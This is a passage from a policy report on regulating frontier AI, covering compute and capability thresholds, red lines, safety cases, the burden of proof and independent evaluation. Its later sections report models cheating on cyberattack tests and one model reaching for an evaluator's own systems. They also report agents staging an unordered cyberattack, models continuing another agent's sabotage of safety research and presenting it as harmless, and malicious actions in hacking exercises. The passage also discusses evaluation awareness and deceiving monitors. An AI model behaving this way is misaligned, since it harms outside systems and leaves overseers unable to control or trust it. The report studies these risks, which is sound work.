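Although efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, growth in spending is a reason to raise it. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Erben and colleagues therefore advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Similarly, the experts who drafted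 the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A company that trains an unremarkable model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 will have to notify the Commission and, if it wants to avoid the extra duties, prove that its model is an exception. Keeping the threshold at this level creates work for companies and the Commission, but it makes it harder for an efficient developer to build a leading model unnoticed. The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without reopening the whole law.

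Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator with few staff who wants to examine the newest models can let the threshold rise with the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, as Erben and colleagues suggest. A ban on dangerous systems needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, and treaty members would have to agree on each cut or let an expert body make it. It is uncertain where to set the ceiling, and the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of progress.

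*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that limits on compute might themselves slow the erosion, since researchers need compute to develop and test more efficient methods. The effect could be small, because researchers can try many ideas on small models first. Barnett therefore thinks, like Scher and colleagues, that governments would also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

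### What compute counts miss

A model's abilities depend partly on compute used after training. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and users can run a model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. No current threshold counts this compute, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). In the paper's example, an ability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if it could reason for longer or make repeated attempts.

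*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much run-time compute. But nobody has established the right weights, and run-time compute depends on what customers do after release. Barnett notes that reasoning on a dangerous scale might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. This argument is weaker for models that are dangerous with little reasoning, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

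Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own research and sells a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴. The European Commission counts the compute used to write non-public training text for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student could therefore stay below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate it. Counting all the teacher's compute would make the rule too broad, since even a tiny student would count as a frontier model.

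Companies can also change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the original developer does this, the Commission adds the compute to the model's total. An outside company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), yet it can remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. The draft treaty described earlier includes a separate cap on further training to address this gap, but the cap would still allow changes that use this little compute.

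Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes from such problems that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against rules that rely on compute alone. It matters less where compute decides only which developers must notify a regulator or test their models, because the developer of a wrongly included model then faces some paperwork, and the regulator can still add a model that the threshold wrongly excluded.

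### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. Frontier companies use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. A company lists dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model reaches a given level.

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, its policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They included filters against weapons-related answers and tighter security for the model's weights. The decision was entirely Anthropic's,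 and another company could have taken the same uncertain results as permission to release the model without these protections.

The EU's underlying test also concerns capability, but it compares models with each other. It will therefore always cover the leading models, even if they are harmless, whereas a threshold based on ability to help with weapons covers any model with that ability, including an old or small one. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes a proposal by experts advising the Commission's research centre to make the EU's comparison measurable. Officials would combine a model's scores on several public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, compare the result with that of a reference model, and update the method every six months. Updates would be necessary because leading models had nearly perfect scores on some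 of the proposed tests by 2025, so those tests could no longer show which models were best.

A more basic weakness of capability thresholds is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can forecast general performance from compute, but Erben and colleagues warn that compute does not reliably predict how well a model will do on an individual task. A company might therefore correctly forecast its next model's average test score and still not know whether the model will be able to help design a virus. Testing unfinished versions during training gives earlier warning, but only of abilities the model has already acquired.

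By then the weights exist, and someone could steal, copy or misuse them even if the company never releases the model. Barnett points out that other states might not be able to verify that the company had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore prefers compute thresholds, which let governments act before potentially uncontrollable capabilities emerge. Capability tests can also miss some of a model's abilities, which a later section covers.

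### Red lines

Red lines state directly what nobody should allow an AI system to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
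- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that states could verify.

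Two months later, a wider campaign took up the idea. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced an appeal during the UN General Assembly on 22 September. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented it, and its first signatories were about 200 prominent politicians and scientists. The campaign asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits with strong enforcement. It suggests possible limits but leaves the choice to governments. At the end of November 2026, no agreement existed. The Bridgetown summit had only asked states to begin discussions on a broader framework.

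The main objection is that red lines are hard to define in terms an inspector could test. For example, agents today may start copies of themselves to divide up a long task, and it is unclear whether a user's general permission would count as explicit approval under the ban on self-copying. "Unduly" has no unit of measurement, and "substantially" requires a baseline, such as what a chemistry student could find out with a search engine. The Hugging Face breach would also be a difficult case. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered, but whether it crossed the Beijing line depends on how much harm counts as serious.

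The existing red lines in EU law are easier to apply because they concern particular uses. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will also prohibit systems designed to generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). To apply that ban, a court can examine the images and how the company designed and sold its product. Courts could not apply a red line against escaping human control in the same way, because it would be of little use if they could apply it only after an escape.

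Arms control offers a partial answer to the objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and no laboratory test can determine intent. But the convention also lists specific chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can measure. An AI treaty could likewise state a broad prohibition, attach tests with fixed pass marks, and use training compute to decide which developers must run them. The tests would need frequent revision, and developers might train their models to pass them. Negotiators would also have to agree on the pass marks, and they could fail to do so even after agreeing on general red lines.

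## What a developer would have to show, and who would judge it

Once a rule covers a model, the developer has to convince somebody that building, using or selling it is safe enough. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have faced similar demands for decades, and many proposals for frontier AI borrow one of their main tools, the safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. Under a checklist, a developer runs the tests that the regulator has chosen. With a safety case, the developer must also explain why the tests justify the conclusion. A complete one contains:

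- a top claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use;
- sub-claims that would together make the top claim true;
- evidence for each sub-claim, such as test results;
- assumptions that the developer relies on without proving them;
- conditions under which the developer will withdraw the case.

Anthropic published outlines of several such arguments in 2024 and thought that a full version could easily run to hundreds of pages.

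*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to nuclear regulation in 1965. Accidents helped spread the method. Britain, for example, required offshore operators to submit safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Aircraft makers likewise have to use analysis and tests to argue that their designs can survive the failure of individual parts.

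The method can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that its writers had treated it as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) recommends using safety cases to decide whether to go ahead with a model, but also discusses the criticism that they give false assurance. An AI company eager to release a model will be tempted to collect favourable evidence and stop there.

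Frontier AI also lacks two things that helped the older industries. Engineers understand how a fuel pipe fails, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights. An aircraft type stays in service for decades and builds up an operating record, while AI companies replace their models within months.

### Inability, control and trust

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

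- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or someone using it, tried.
- Control: the system might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not try.
- Deference: the system is far beyond human understanding, and credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Inability is the easiest to argue, because specialists can ask a model to do something dangerous and watch it fail. To argue for control, the developer stages attacks on its own safeguards. Evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to find, because a model that behaves well under supervision may still behave badly later. Deference depends on trustworthiness, because someone must first show that the AI advisers are honest.

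To counter one-sided evidence, Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also read a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. A risk case for the Nimrod might have included the fire hazard that the original team missed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, shows how one leading company now approaches the problem. It covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring. The company would, for instance, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and automatically pause a training run if a monitor detects danger. These are control and trustworthiness arguments. An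 inability argument was already hard to sustain for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's own framework.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines ask staff to write down dissenting views before a run and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also require approval from the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one layer of management could not approve a run alone. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. He considers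 the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks omits risks nobody has thought of.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new agent to repair software inside the company for six months. The top claim is that the agent will not seriously damage anyone else's computer systems. The numbers below are invented.

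| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the agent cannot break into a well-defended network | It failed on all 200 realistic practice targets | The testers brought out its full ability |
| Control: if it tried, isolation and monitoring would stop it | None of 1,000 staged escape attempts succeeded | The staged attempts were at least as clever as the agent's own would be |
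| Trustworthiness: it would not try | It made no attempt in 30,000 supervised tasks | It behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is watching |

The company promises to withdraw the case if it retrains the agent, connects it to the internet or records a genuine escape attempt.

As an agent's ability grows, the inability claim fails first. If a break-in takes a human specialist 80 hours and the agent's time horizon for such work is 10 hours, the horizon will reach 80 hours after three doublings, or about 11 months at METR's latest rate. The claim becomes false well before then, because the time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and even a 2% chance would contradict "cannot".

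The company then has to rely on control, which holds only until the agent finds a way out that the red team did not think of. Trustworthiness might in principle survive any increase in ability, but the evidence for it gets weaker because a more capable agent is better at telling a test from real work. A sound safety case could therefore become worthless within a year, which is why the conditions for withdrawal matter.

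### How many tests a numerical limit needs

Regulators in older industries often express "safe enough" as a number. Aircraft makers must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. American nuclear regulators want reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Anthropic also thinks an AI safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

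Testing alone can provide such a bound, but it takes a great many tests. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limiting value follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the example above, 1,000 failed escapes show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed, and 30,000 clean tasks show only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about one in 10,000. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. At an hour each, 3 million trials would take one copy of the agent about 340 years. A thousand copies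 could finish in about four months, slightly longer than METR's latest doubling time.

Even a failure rate of one in a million tasks may be too high. If customers gave the agent 5 million tasks a day, that rate would permit five failures a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer might learn little more from three million rewordings of 300 scenarios than from 300 trials, which give a bound of only 1%. OpenAI found that its tests did not sufficiently resemble real use when employees began using a model that could work on a task for a long time, and the model failed in ways the tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that tests should match the variety and length of the tasks a model will get in practice. Tests of ordinary chatbots can have the same problem. According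 to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 argues that tests with a single prompt can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could pass any number of trials and still misbehave afterwards.

Engineers reduce the number of trials by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million. Testers then need only about 3,000 trials of each without a failure, though their overall confidence is slightly lower. But it is less safe to assume that failures are unrelated with AI than with mechanical parts, because an agent that can deceive one monitor may well deceive another based on a similar model.

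Superintelligence poses a further difficulty for numerical limits because nobody can run trials that might end in human extinction. Developers would have to test for warning signs and estimate the rest. The limit would also need to be very low. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths a year. Experts would have to base much of the estimate on judgement, and they disagree about the risk by several orders of magnitude. Publishing a number would still require them to state their assumptions, but a regulator would be unwise to treat the number like a measured failure rate for an aircraft engine.

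### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers would rather replace testing with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of violating it stays below a limit.

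For an AI system that controls traffic lights, the world model would cover the junction and its signals, and the specification would forbid green lights for crossing streams of traffic. The verifier would need to examine only the signal plan, not the AI's inner workings. This is the approach's main attraction, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. People could have a powerful but untrusted system write the plan and the proof, then use a small, well-understood program to reject any proof with an error.

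Programmers have already proved important properties of real software. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could reduce that labor. But the seL4 proof holds only if the processor works correctly, so a hardware fault could still make the program fail.

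That dependence on assumptions is the main objection to guaranteed safety for general-purpose AI. Nobody has a mathematical model of how a conversation might influence an election, or of every effect a new molecule has on the body. "Cause no serious harm" is also much harder to write as a formula than a rule about green lights. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". Supporters can reply that proofs would be valuable even for limited tasks, such as designing chips or running a power grid, and that people might be content with a superintelligence that did only those. Companies would then have to give up much of the generality that makes frontier models profitable.

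For general-purpose models, the realistic alternative is to have experts judge the safety case by looking for flaws in it. They can consider evidence that fits no formula, but they may reach different verdicts on the same case.

### The burden of proof

When experts cannot agree on whether a model is safe, its release depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer must hold the model back if it has to show that the model is safe, but can release it if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

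In the United States, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For chemicals already in use, however, a 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that the risk was unreasonable before restricting them. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not justified it sufficiently.

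A draft bill that Anthropic showed to American lawmakers in October 2026 resembles the chemicals law in this respect. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Such a rule could work for a model that has already helped someone plan an attack, but it would do little about a system whose danger nobody could yet demonstrate. By the time a superintelligence posed an imminent risk, it might be too late to stop it.

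By 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI were both proposing to put more of the burden on developers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's new outline for legislation would let the government stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that progress beyond successive capability thresholds should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can still reliably detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the rule.

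OpenAI would define its thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower figure is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Unlike the tests that leading models have already mastered, perplexity has no pass mark. But the result depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures would be hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

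Critics can object that no developer could ever prove a powerful system safe, so requiring developers to do so would in effect ban such systems. That objection is fair if the law requires proof of safety without specifying what evidence would count. If regulators had to publish their criteria in advance, they would at least have to say openly if no attainable evidence would satisfy them for superintelligence.

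### The case for an earlier gate

Company policies used to focus on release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before the company deployed a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field. It also required safeguards during development, but only for models at the next level, "Critical".

The Hugging Face breach showed the weakness of a safety review held only at release, because most of the problems came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Internal use can also do lasting harm if a company lets a misaligned model help build its successor, and a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. A regulator might therefore require a safety case at three points, with different evidence at each.

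| Gate | Evidence available | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts, the behaviour of earlier models, tests of isolation and security | Escape during training; theft of the weights |
| Before internal use | Tests of the trained model | Damage by agents inside the company; a flawed model shaping its successor |
| Before release | All earlier tests and the record of internal use | Misuse or accidents among customers |

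OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes something similar within one company. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training it has no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system to find weaknesses. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but no outsider can veto them.

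Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Companies would then wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop stronger ones. At METR's latest rate, 90 days is most of a doubling period, so the delay would be substantial for a company that relies on AI for its research. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says it will extend the delay if security and safety have not improved enough by then.

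The earliest gate has the weakest evidence. It would also be burdensome if it applied to companies' many small experiments, so a regulator would probably restrict it to training runs above a compute threshold. OpenAI's more fundamental reason for caution is that real use reveals faults that tests miss, so it took the failures of its long-running model as support for releasing systems gradually. Gradual release is compatible with several gates if each one allows only slightly more users or tools. But a company can learn from its errors only if it survives them, and it may not survive errors made near superintelligence.

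### What evaluators can see

A developer that judges its own safety case has a conflict of interest. Independent evaluation means testing by people who do not answer to the developer, and its value depends heavily on access. An evaluator who can only send prompts, like a customer, may find a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, since safeguards may be hiding it. With the safeguards switched off and the model's reasoning visible, the evaluator can measure ability more accurately. With access to the weights, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings. To find out whether the developer ignored warnings, the evaluator also needs access to its records and staff.

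Outside testers can find security flaws even with modest access. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the American and British AI security institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the full attack succeeded about half the time.

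Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and are meant to see much more. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
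| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models kept for internal use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read Slack, which employees use to talk to each other, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.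 An employee who wants to report that a manager buried a bad result would therefore have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

Even generous access doesn't help much if evaluators lack time. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

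The companies and the evaluators also disagree about what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, though Amodei had promised the opposite. Anthropic says evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major cuts. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions.

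Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report could tell rivals how to train a better model. But the training method that makes a model valuable may also make it deceptive, so a company can sincerely regard the most important finding as a trade secret. A law could require evaluators to give the full report to a regulator in confidence and publish a shorter version. That would protect the secret without letting the company decide who learns of the danger.

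### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant commercial business. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

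The energy company Enron is a well-known warning from financial auditing. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and would forbid companies to make payment depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours. These rules are useful, but a company could still hire a more lenient firm next time. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a better arrangement. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories,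 the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

Factory emissions are easier to recheck than a judgement about alignment, so AI evaluators might improve less under the same rules. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be difficult while so few organisations can assess frontier models. A central fund raised from all frontier developers could be set up sooner, and a regulator could at least choose the evaluator.

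### Accepting another country's findings

If every government demanded its own full evaluation, a developer might have to repeat the same work dozens of times, and most countries lack the specialists to run one. Governments could instead accept each other's findings. In February 2025 the data company Scale AI announced a voluntary scheme along these lines with the American institute. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes tests that a developer could take once, then share the results with institutes in other countries. Scale promised only to share results, and the scheme does not oblige other governments to accept them.

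Acceptance would require agreement on what counts as good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with shared definitions of such evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Governments could adopt its technical methods, but they would have little reason to let the companies decide what counts as a pass. Even identical methods might not be enough, since the institutes found in joint tests that small differences in set-up could change the results.

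Aviation shows both the value and the danger of mutual acceptance. Regulators around the world rely on each other's approvals, so a new airliner doesn't need a complete set of tests in every country. In 2017 the United States approved the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and other countries largely accepted its decision. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did, and European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

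An AI agreement could follow that practice. Governments would normally accept a foreign evaluation, but could repeat a sample of its tests and withdraw their acceptance at any time. A small country would need only a few specialists to do this, and could share them with its neighbours. But repeating the tests would also require access to the model, which the developer or its government might refuse.

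## What present safety research can and cannot show

A regulator that can repeat another country's evaluation still depends on the methods researchers have invented. These methods regularly find faults in current models but are much worse at showing that a model has none.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second in its series, is the broadest summary of expert opinion on this. It was published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the text, so it does not commit any government.

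The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* also quotes the report's statement that it is unclear whether present safeguards will work on more capable systems. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. However, the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that many safeguards are improving.

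*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also mentions the report's "evidence dilemma". Governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late, while those that act early may adopt rules that don't work.

### Tests of dangerous ability

To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators give a model a harmful task, or a harmless one that needs the same skills, and measure how often it succeeds. Most such tests are sets of questions or simulated computer networks, because a computer can mark them. This works less well for biology, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses might be little help to someone with no laboratory experience.

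*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

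Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

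The trial cannot rule out that AI helps novices, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them keep improving, and an attacker could combine models with specialised tools. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The models had also done well on written biology tests but gave beginners only modest help, which is a reason not to read too much into high scores.

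Even when a computer marks the task, a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more compute, so a test with a tight limit can make a dangerous model look safe. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyberattack ability. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems.

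### Tests of behaviour

Evaluators also need to know what a model would do with its abilities. They stage a situation where the model could misbehave, run it many times or in many variations, and count how often the model misbehaves. Another AI model usually reads the transcripts first, and people check its judgements.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes a test of four Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and was asked to do safety research, some of which would have threatened the model's own continued operation. Across 297 scenarios, UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged the work without prompting.

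The institute then gave the models records of tasks in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, contradicting its own reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5–8% of cases. The records were artificial, but a company that uses several models could easily have one take over another's unfinished work.

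The tests found no unprompted sabotage, but they exclude only sabotage rates above about 1%, and only in situations like the ones tested. This estimate uses the 3/n rule from the previous section and assumes that each scenario counts as one independent trial.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the situation. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra. But in simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The sabotage test alone would not have revealed this problem. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

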